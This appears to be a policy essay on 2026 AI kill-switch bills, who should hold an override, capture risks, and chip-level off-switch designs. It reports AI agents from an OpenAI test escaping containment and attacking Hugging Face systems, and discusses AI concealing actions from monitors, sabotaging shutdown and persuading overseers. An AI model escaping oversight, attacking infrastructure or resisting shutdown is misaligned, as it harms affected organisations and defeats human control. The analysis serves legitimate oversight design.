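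The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers any AI system whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to firms that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

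The revenue test would leave out a new company with a very capable model and no sales yet, as well as a developer that published its model's weights and earned little from the model. But the bill requires the Department of Homeland Security to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after, and to consider how firms make their weights available. The department could therefore close these gaps without a new act of Congress.

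Covered firms would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the department would also have to consider milder steps, such as throttling, disabling one capability, or moving services that rely on the model to a backup or an earlier version. The list does not explicitly include halting a training run, although "shut down" might cover it.

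The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue an emergency order through the department's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order must be proportionate, and it requires a finding that a "covered incident" has occurred. An incident can qualify in any of four ways:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
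- the system, acting as nobody intended, causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second item on the list requires actual harm, so the Secretary could sometimes act before anyone was hurt, but something on the list must already have happened. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who supports the bill, says it lets the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). His statement goes further than the bill, which uses the phrase "credible risk" in the passage on what firms must be able to do, not in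 the one on emergency orders.

A firm that received an order would have to carry it out "as soon as practicable", preserve the weights and records, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify this through audits or inspections. The firm would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in effect meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The firm could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

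Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. These are large sums for a firm that only just meets the revenue test, since $500 million a year is about $1.4 million a day. They weigh much less on the biggest developers. The two amounts balance at

$20 million × 365 = $7.3 billion a year,

so a firm earning more than that from a system would take in more each day by leaving it on than it could lose in fines. The government could also sue, and a company that defied a court would risk far more than the fine, but that route is slower.

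The bill creates no physical way to shut down an AI from outside the firm. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* confirms that the developer would carry out any shutdown, and that Homeland Security would have neither direct access to the developer's servers nor a switch of its own. Of the things an independent override needs, the bill supplies the legal order but relies on the firm to provide the information and carry out the shutdown.

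Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). House Democrats had just elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, and he wanted a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### Would the Act have covered Hugging Face?

Lieu and Moran say in their announcement that the bill "addresses the problems caused by" the Hugging Face break-in. This is doubtful, because the bill covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in a test.

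The sponsors' reading has some support in the bill, which defines red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) as testing in a controlled environment. The agents had left any controlled environment once they were running commands on Hugging Face's computers. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the evaluation was structured testing throughout, and that only its containment had failed.

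It is also unclear whether the bill covers the unreleased OpenAI research model that led the attack. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering systems offered to third parties, which would exclude that model. But the requirement to serve outside customers appears in the bill's definition of the firm, and its definition of the technology mentions only the cost of computing. OpenAI might therefore be a covered firm because of its commercial products, and its expensive internal models might count as covered technology. A court could also read the two definitions together and decide that the internal models are not covered.

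The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and a firm might test less if it had to report every instance to the government. But firms also remove safeguards during tests. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software surrounding its public ChatGPT product could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same evaluation. The bill therefore leaves out the setting in which this model was most dangerous. Congress could fix this by ending the exclusion as soon as a system acts outside its test environment. The department could not do so alone, because its power to update definitions doesn't extend to the definition of a covered incident.

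The bill might have applied to the earlier warning signs. The agents first reached the internet in May during training, which is not obviously "structured testing". The bill lists getting around a safety restriction without permission as an example of a loss-of-control scenario. If the model counted as covered technology, and if a team's observation counted as the company's awareness, OpenAI would have had to report to the government in June.

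### Other powers to order a stop

The US government has already forced frontier models offline once, using a law written for another purpose. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive after concluding that the safeguards on Anthropic's two most powerful models could not prevent catastrophic cyberattacks, and both went offline. In *AI already too powerful*, Lieu uses this episode to argue for his bill, because officials had to improvise with a trade measure that gave them no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. The episode also shows that a government order can work without any special switch when the firm obeys.

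News reports call two different bills in Congress "kill switch" bills. Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act is in the House. The AI Emergency Button Act, a Senate bill by John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, would let the companies decide whether to use the switch. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried to pass his bill on 16 September by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul blocked it, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for analysing prescriptions. His objection has some force against an open-ended mandate, but much less against the House bill, which sets cost and revenue thresholds.

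The table compares the main powers that lawmakers have proposed or enacted.

| Measure | Who orders the stop | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | Secretary of Homeland Security | a covered incident has occurred | in committee on 26 November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | the developer | the developer's own judgement | no fast-track vote |
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Secretary of Commerce | "imminent catastrophic risk" | introduced in July; sponsors revising it |
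| SAFE AI Act (House) | federal government | "serious and immediate danger" | outline of 19 November |
| California's proposal | state officials | compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe, or serious risk of loss of control | recommendations only |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | breach of the rules, or serious systemic risk | law |

The FRONTIER Act may be the best fit for an incident like the one in July, because it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's development work as well as its products. As first introduced, the act would also preempt some state rules, but one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, described a new version in November that would keep stricter state laws. Senators have been negotiating a separate bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

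California has gone furthest in describing how an emergency order would work. In September, Governor Newsom ordered a study of a kill switch and told state agencies to draft new AI safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). This led to a November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the report's main proposals: state standards, independent testing both during training and after release, and authority to order an immediate shutdown. The state could also cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI.

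Under the California proposal, a shutdown order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift it once the danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate afterwards. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that the proposal binds no one until the legislature acts. Legislators return on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue the plan.

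CalMatters describes the shutdown power as one for cases in which companies refuse to act, which is when an order alone is weakest. Wiblin, who supports the plan and would go further, writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that it requires firms to build kill switches their own AI systems can't compromise. The switches would be independent of the AI systems, but the firms would still control them.

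Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act already gives the European Commission a power of this kind. The Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that does not comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a firm with a turnover of $50 billion, 3% would be $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of fines at the maximum rate under the House bill. But withdrawing a model from the European market doesn't stop it from running in America, and the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale.

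All of these measures leave the firm to carry out the order to stop, and none requires a breaker, chip or other physical mechanism outside the firm's control. They differ in who may give the order and on what evidence.

### Three deadlines and the July incident

The government also has to receive the evidence in time, and the proposals set different deadlines. The House bill gives a firm 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. SB 53 also allows 15 days, but only 24 hours when there is an imminent threat, according to *SB53 APCP analysis* (2025), a California Assembly committee's summary of the bill. The state's expert panel wants to shorten the 15 days to 48 hours.

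The next table compares each deadline with the incident. Each row counts time from a different assumed starting event, and the table does not cover whether each law would have applied.

| Event that starts the clock | Report due after 24 hours | After 48 hours | After 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents first reach the internet (26 May) | 27 May | 28 May | 10 June |
| OpenAI opens a security incident (5 July) | 6 July | 7 July | 20 July |
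| First recovered action of the attack (9 July) | 10 July | 11 July | 24 July |
| OpenAI's security alert (19 July) | 20 July | 21 July | 3 August |
| OpenAI connects its agents to the attack (20 July) | 21 July | 22 July | 4 August |

The last row is the most likely legal reading, because a firm can hardly report an incident before it knows one has happened. On that reading, even the 24-hour deadline falls eight days after Hugging Face cut off the agents. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, as fast as the strictest rule would have required, but the disclosure did not help stop the attack.

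The length of the deadline matters most in the second row. If the early July outage had been reportable, the government would have received a report before the attack on Hugging Face began under a 24-hour or 48-hour rule, but a week after it ended under a 15-day rule. If the deadline had run from the May events, any of the three rules would have been early enough.

So what firms must report matters more than how many hours they have to report it. The revised FRONTIER Act would reportedly add penalties relating to near misses (events that could have caused harm but didn't) and broaden incident reporting. A rule like that could have started the reporting period in May, if someone at OpenAI had recognised the activity as a near miss.

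Near-miss reporting would also bring in many reports that lead nowhere. Suppose that an agency receives 500 a year, and that two of them come before a serious incident. Suppose too that its analysts correctly flag 90% of the serious ones and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. They would flag

2 × 0.9 + 498 × 0.05 ≈ 27 reports,

of which about two, or 7%, would point to real danger. The numbers are invented, but any rare event gives a similar result. An agency that shut down a major AI service every time would do so about 25 times a year for nothing, and would soon lose either its nerve or its powers.

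A report on the May events would have described some notes on a server and some forbidden internet access, both of which OpenAI's own staff had seen without alarm. This falls well short of the "compelling evidence" of imminent catastrophe that California's proposal requires before an order. Requiring less evidence for a full shutdown would make the power easier to abuse. Such evidence would better suit a smaller power to pause one set of tests until the firm explained what its agents were doing. In early July, such a pause would have delayed some research by a few days.

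## Deciding who holds the switch, and the risk of capture

Someone would have had to hold even the small power to pause OpenAI's tests in early July. Whoever holds such a power can shut down a system that should have kept running (a wrongful stop) or leave a dangerous one on (a blocked stop). Honest mistakes can cause either failure, and so can capture, in which the holder comes to serve a firm, a government faction or an AI system instead of the public.

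Nobody has yet run an independent override, so no potential holder has a track record. The nearest evidence comes from two actions that the US government took in 2026 against Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the directive that Lieu cites in support of his bill. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

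The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export and takes effect at once, without public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that officials had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter's legal grounds were a power to place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The government had never before used these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

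The government and Anthropic disagree about what prompted the order. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. In the government's account, which Rozenshtein takes from the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, the flaw made a cyber weapon usable, and officials turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused their request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. In the company's own tests, several weaker models found the same software flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the one working attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but CEPA, a think tank that works on European policy, says American and British reviewers had both examined Fable before its release.

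The department ended the stop in stages, letting certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again on 26 June and lifting the controls on Fable on 30 June, after 18 days. The public got Fable back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, it said, blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also rejected more harmless requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

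Customers lost the two newest models but kept older ones such as Claude Opus 4.8, so for many the stop was probably a downgrade rather than a complete outage. Customers abroad had the least recourse. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* describes Britain losing the technology without warning because of a letter from another country's government.

No court ever ruled on the order. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company that had used Fable, asked a federal court to cancel it. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A stop that lasts less than three weeks can therefore escape judicial review, even when the challenge to it is serious. For years the Commerce Department had treated remote use of software as a service, not an export, and Harvard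 Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the reading behind the new order "a considerable stretch".

### The Pentagon's blacklist

In a contract dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded "all lawful use". On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) quotes Hegseth's reason, that troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the government also banned defence contractors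 from doing any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to the military.

These were powers over purchasing. No model went offline, and the public could still use Claude. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove it and told contractors to stop using it in defence work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Hegseth's formal grounds of 3 March were that Claude posed a significant risk inside military systems and that no milder measure was reasonably available.

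The Pentagon relied on two statutes to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and two courts reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation under the first statute was unlawful. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her as writing that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She pointed out that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with a company it claimed to fear as a saboteur. In Washington, an appeals court upheld the designation under the second statute 2–1 on 25 September. The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude to refuse national-security tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

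Much of the difference came from the wording of the two laws. The first requires sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and Lin held that a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith did not fit. The second covers manipulation by "any person", so the appeals judges considered Anthropic's actions and not its motives. Anyone drafting an override law also has to decide whether the trigger should depend on a firm's intentions. A trigger that ignores them is quick to apply in an emergency, but it can also reach a firm that has done nothing more than disagree with the government.

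Lin's final judgment came 177 days after the formal designation, almost as long as the Pentagon had allowed for removing Claude, and the appeals court's came after 206 days. Interim rulings came sooner but were mixed. By 8 April a California judge had blocked plans for the wider government ban, but the appeals court had declined to suspend the Pentagon's own designation, even though it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)). A week after Lin's ruling, an official insisted that the company was still a designated risk, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. The second designation was still in force, and it survived the September ruling.

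### Who decides, what goes off, and when

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers want kill switches while it remains "dangerously unclear" who activates them, what they shut off, and when that is justified.

The June order did poorly on all of them. One Cabinet secretary signed it, with no public hearing or outside approval. It was written to shut off foreigners but in practice shut off everybody. There was no published standard for how serious a flaw had to be to justify such an order. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports Anthropic's warning that applying the same standard to everyone would halt essentially all new releases by the leading developers. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, agrees with Lieu that officials had no milder remedy,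 and adds that they also had no trusted process for evaluating models.

The three answers depend on one another. A holder who can only pause one set of tests for a few days can reasonably act alone on weak evidence, but one who can switch off a model with hundreds of millions of users needs stronger evidence and should probably need someone else's agreement.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) adds another party, the "intervention owner", who has technical control of the mechanism and can carry out the order. This may be the developer, but it could also be a cloud company or a network operator. Even an official with full legal authority must work out where the incident is coming from, the least disruptive way to halt it, and whom to call before giving an order.

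### The candidates

The firm knows its system best and can act fastest, so it should keep its own switch no matter who else has one. It cannot be the only holder, because it profits from leaving the system on. The events of June showed how hard it is for outsiders to assess the firm's judgement. If Anthropic's tests are right, it was reasonable to keep Fable running. But a reckless company would have given the same answer that Friday, and officials could not have worked out in an afternoon which kind of company they were dealing with.

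A government department has legal force, intelligence sources and staff on duty at night. It can also act quickly, and according to CEPA, Fable went offline within 24 hours of a corporate complaint. But the department's head answers to a president or prime minister who may be in a dispute with the firm, and other parts of the same government may be the firm's customers. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the House bill's shutdown power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve emergencies. The events of 2026 give this prediction some support. He also expects firms to meet the government's minimum and stop competing on safety, but that objection applies to any mandatory standard, whoever holds the switch.

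Courts are the most independent of the existing institutions, and they hear both sides and give reasons. But they wait for someone to bring a case and seldom have technical staff, so a judge is better placed to confirm a stop than to start one. American surveillance law offers a workable model, in which the Attorney General can authorise an emergency wiretap but must apply to a court within seven days. Under a similar rule, the government would have had to justify the Fable order to a judge by 19 June or let it lapse, without any customer having to sue.

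An independent regulator could combine expertise with some distance from politics. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. But a regulator that is independent by law may not be independent in practice. President Trump dismissed one of the commission's members in June 2025, before the end of his term. A regulator is also likely to be close to the industry it oversees, since few people outside that industry understand the systems.

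An international body would answer the British complaint, because no single government could use it against a rival or cut off an ally. But it would have great trouble acting, because the United States and China, which hold most of the computing power for frontier AI, would both have to admit it and obey it. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, but in almost seventy years states have never given it the power to shut down a reactor. A similar body for AI could more plausibly supply evidence or hold one of several keys.

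### Capture by firms

A switch holder without its own experts has to borrow them. When Anthropic's models came back in June, the company promised to place technical staff alongside government evaluators, create teams to work on the government's priorities, and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing. This help would improve the tests, but the people checking Anthropic's models would rely on engineers and hardware that Anthropic could withdraw. A compulsory levy on all developers could pay for the same staff and computers without giving any one firm that leverage.

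An override holder can also depend, more subtly, on a firm's services. Anthropic was the first frontier developer on the Pentagon's classified networks, and removing its products was a 180-day job. An override holder that ran its own work on the system it was supposed to stop would lose its tools by stopping it, so even an honest official would hesitate.

Capture by firms can also cause wrongful stops. A company might report a competitor's flaw to get the competitor's product withdrawn, or lobby for rules that only the largest firms can meet. Kahn reports that Sacks has accused Anthropic of the latter, calling it "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amazon stood to lose money when Fable went offline, yet its researchers' findings reached the government, which counts against the assumption that an investor will always protect its stake. But Amazon was Anthropic's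 shareholder, its supplier and the source of the evidence against it, and officials with few other sources would struggle to judge such a report independently.

### Capture by a government

Several facts suggest the June order was aimed at a disfavoured firm. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court, it reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities, and Hegseth publicly celebrated. Other facts suggest otherwise. A real report prompted the order, and the government lifted it in 18 days. According to Mayer Brown, another developer said on 26 June that it was also limiting a new release to trusted partners at the government's request. Anthropic had also advertised Mythos as too dangerous for general release, so officials could claim to be taking the company at its word. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis says the order may have reflected a legitimate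 security concern and rejects the idea that Washington was deliberately cutting off Europe.

The public evidence doesn't establish the motive. When an order comes in a confidential letter and there is no published standard, it is hard to tell whether the order is honest or vindictive, which also hurts the officials if they acted in good faith. Published criteria and written reasons would give a court or a legislature something to compare with the facts, though they would not prevent abuse.

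The worst version of government capture is a seizure of power. Coups have always needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and their ability to refuse has checked ambitious leaders. AI systems that could do those people's work would remove that check. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, analyses this risk and describes three dangers: AI systems built to be openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to the most capable systems.

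An override bears most directly on the last of these. A government that could switch off everyone's AI except its own would gain exclusive access without building anything. But the same override could stop a coup if someone outside the government held it, because AI systems doing the work of an army or a civil service would still need data centres. This is a reason for the override to cover the government's own systems, and for at least some of its holders to be people the head of government cannot appoint or dismiss. The Forethought analysis concerns a future possibility, since present systems can't replace an army. But a switch built now may still be in place when they can, and its first holders will find it easier to set limits than later holders will.

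### Persuasion by AI systems

An AI system could also influence the people who decide, by arguing with them directly or by writing the briefings they read. The best evidence on direct argument comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether the persuader was human or AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

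The AI systems moved people about 13 points more than the neutral chat did. Every group of human persuaders did worse, despite cash prizes.

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people (132) | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament (87) | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including 4 world champions (56) | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
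| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% in the human groups. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Persuasion was more closely related to the number of factual claims than to the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

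It is uncertain how far this carries over to officials, because Hackenburg and colleagues did not test any. Their participants were paid volunteers who talked alone to a stranger and had nothing at stake except part of a pound in the last study. An official deciding on a shutdown has colleagues, opposing advice and a career at risk. Knowledge of the issue reduced the AI's lead over humans only modestly, from 7.0 points among less informed participants to 5.4 among better informed ones. The systems were also following instructions to persuade, so the results show their ability to do so but not whether an AI would try to influence an official unprompted.

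When the researchers went back to participants in September, 5 to 10 months later, the AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about slow decisions such as legislation, but in an emergency, even an hour's hesitation by the person holding the switch may be too long. An official may also consult the same assistant every day, and nobody has measured whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

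The finding about speed suggests a simple precaution. The people who hold the switch could refuse to converse with the AI under suspicion and accept its case, or the firm's, only as a short written statement that someone else has checked. Even then, the AI might be as persuasive as a trained debater, but courts already accept that risk.

### Sharing the switch

Each candidate is exposed to a different kind of pressure, which is the best argument for giving several of them a key and requiring a quorum. Suppose that there are five holders, that each has a 10% chance of being under someone's control when a decision comes, and that these chances are independent. If any three can order a stop, a captor who wants a wrongful stop needs three of them. A captor who wants to block a stop also needs three, since that leaves only two honest holders. The chance of controlling at least three is

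10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or 0.86%, about a twelfth of the risk with a single holder.

Changing the quorum makes one failure less likely and the other more likely. If two keys out of five are enough, the chance of a wrongful stop rises to 8.1%, while the chance of a blocked stop falls to 0.05%. The right rule depends on which failure would be worse, and that can differ by stage. Two keys might be enough for a pause of a few days, with four needed to extend it. A captor would then have an 8.1% chance of causing a short interruption but only a 0.05% chance of causing a long one. However, a captor trying to end a justified stop early would also have an 8.1% chance of succeeding.

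All of these figures assume independence. Now add a 5% chance that one common cause captures all five holders at once. For the three-of-five rule, the chance of failure becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.058,

or 5.8%, nearly seven times as high.

| Keys needed | Wrongful stop | Blocked stop | Wrongful stop, with common cause | Blocked stop, with common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
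| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% | 5.0% | 12.7% |

No quorum rule gets either failure below 5%, because the common cause has a 5% chance of occurring and defeats every rule. Adding holders barely helps. With nine holders and a quorum of five, the risk would be 0.09% without the common cause, but it is still 5.1% with it. Halving each holder's own risk of capture, from 10% to 5%, also brings the total only to 5.1%, while cutting the common cause from 5% to 1% brings it to 1.8%. These inputs are invented, but reducing the common cause helps most whenever it is much more likely than three separate captures.

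Concentration in the AI industry can expose all five holders of the switch to the same influence. If there were fifty developers and many cloud companies, a firm that gained influence over one holder would probably have none over the others. With only a few, all five may store their files with the same cloud company, hire experts from the same laboratories and read summaries that the same model wrote. A flaw or hidden loyalty in that model would then affect all five at once. A president who appoints all five creates a similar risk, however many firms there are.

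The holders therefore need different appointers, budgets and suppliers, and at least some should get their information from people who don't use the same AI system as the rest. A panel might include a judge, a federal regulator, a state emergency official, a grid engineer and a nominee of an allied government. Assembling the panel would take longer than reaching a single official. But if each member can be reached within half an hour 90% of the time, at least three of the five will be available 99% of the time, while a rule requiring all five would often fail.

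If the firm's staff have to carry out a stop, even a well-chosen panel can only order it. The firm then has a veto that the quorum calculation leaves out. If there is a 10% chance that the firm refuses, there is at least a 10% chance that a stop is blocked, whatever the quorum rule. Removing the veto requires a mechanism that responds directly to the panel's members, such as a chip that checks their cryptographic keys or a breaker in a building the firm cannot enter.

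## Building the switch into the chips

If a chip ran only while it had recent permission from outside, the firm could not veto a shutdown. Whoever held the switch could stop a system by not renewing the permission, and nobody inside the data centre would have to carry out an order. No such chip exists, but *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a detailed circuit design for one.

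### How an embedded off-switch works

Petrie starts from the problem that an "off" signal may never arrive. The chip could be in an unknown place, behind shielding or without an internet connection. His design is therefore a dead man's switch, which halts the machine unless someone keeps confirming that it may continue. It works in six steps:

1. When the chip powers up, its usage allowance is zero and it can't compute.
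2. A small circuit on the chip, called a security block, generates a random number. The chip sends this number to an outside authority, probably by way of the chip's owner.
3. If the authority approves, it signs the number with a private key that only it holds. The signed number is the operating licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a matching public key, which the manufacturer has fixed permanently into the circuit.
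5. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
6. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing its share of the chip's work until a new licence arrives.

The fresh random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. It is 128 bits long, and Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new number matching an old one would be about one in ten trillion trillion. The chip stores only the public key, which can check signatures but can't create them, so taking the chip apart would not let anyone write licences.

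Thousands of these blocks would be spread through each chip, and each would do a small but indispensable job, such as adding numbers or routing data. In most computer security, the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once. Here the attacker would have to get past thousands of separate blocks on every chip without damaging the work they do. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use

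10,000 × 40,000 / 80 billion = 0.5%

of the transistors in Nvidia's H100 accelerator. That may be too low. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of the field by a computer scientist at the University of Chester, considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget once designers add protection against physical attack. But even blocks four times as large would take up only 2% of the chip.

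The allowance counts operations, not hours, so the chip does not need a trustworthy clock. A licence that lasts a day at full load would last two days at half load. A chip that loses power also loses its allowance and needs new licences for its blocks before it can restart.

The authority would have to sign many licences. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, renewing twice a day, which would require two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. Computers would have to sign the licences automatically, and the people in charge would intervene by telling those computers to stop. The signing computers would therefore need as much protection from firms and AI systems as the chips do.

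### How long a licence should last

Suppose each licence lasts 24 hours at full load and chips renew at different times of day, each when its licence runs out. When the authority starts refusing renewals, each chip has between 0 and 24 hours left, or 12 on average. Agents working at the average pace of those that attacked Hugging Face could take about 1,760 more actions in 12 hours. Those agents took two days to reach the company's production systems, so refusing renewals at the start of the attack would have stopped them in time with a 24-hour licence, but probably not with a week-long one.

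A shorter licence lets the authority stop chips sooner but makes outages worse, because a chip stops whether the authority refuses to renew its licence or breaks down and can't. With 24-hour licences, a six-hour breakdown would stop a quarter of all chips, and one longer than a day would stop all of them.

| Licence length | Longest run after refusal | Average run after refusal | Breakdown that stops every chip |
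|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | longer than 1 hour |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours | longer than 24 hours |
| 7 days | 7 days | 3.5 days | longer than 7 days |

Renewing early protects chips from short breakdowns but delays a deliberate shutdown. If chips topped up to a full 24 hours every 12 hours, none would stop until a breakdown had lasted 12 hours. But after a refusal to renew, every chip would have at least 12 hours left, and the average would rise to 18.

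Petrie favours licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore communication, if necessary by satellite or by physically carrying the data. This makes sense for stolen or smuggled chips, which are among his main concerns. Waiting days for a licence to expire is too slow for an attack like the one in July, so the holder of an override would need a faster method for the first hours.

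### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

If the licensing system breaks down, it does less harm if chips with expired licences slow down instead of stopping. The Center for a New American Security's 2024 proposal is one of a family of licensing schemes that allow either. As Ansari describes them, a dedicated processor on the chip holds a signed certificate that a regulator renews periodically, and the chip slows or halts once the certificate lapses. In a version from the research organisation RAND, an unlicensed chip would run at 1% of its normal performance. RAND compared this to a product Intel already sells that unlocks processor features for a fee.

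Petrie's design differs from these mainly in having thousands of separate checks instead of a single processor that an attacker could focus on. He had earlier proposed a simpler version in firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. That version could be ready sooner because it would use chips' existing security hardware, but it would be easier to defeat.

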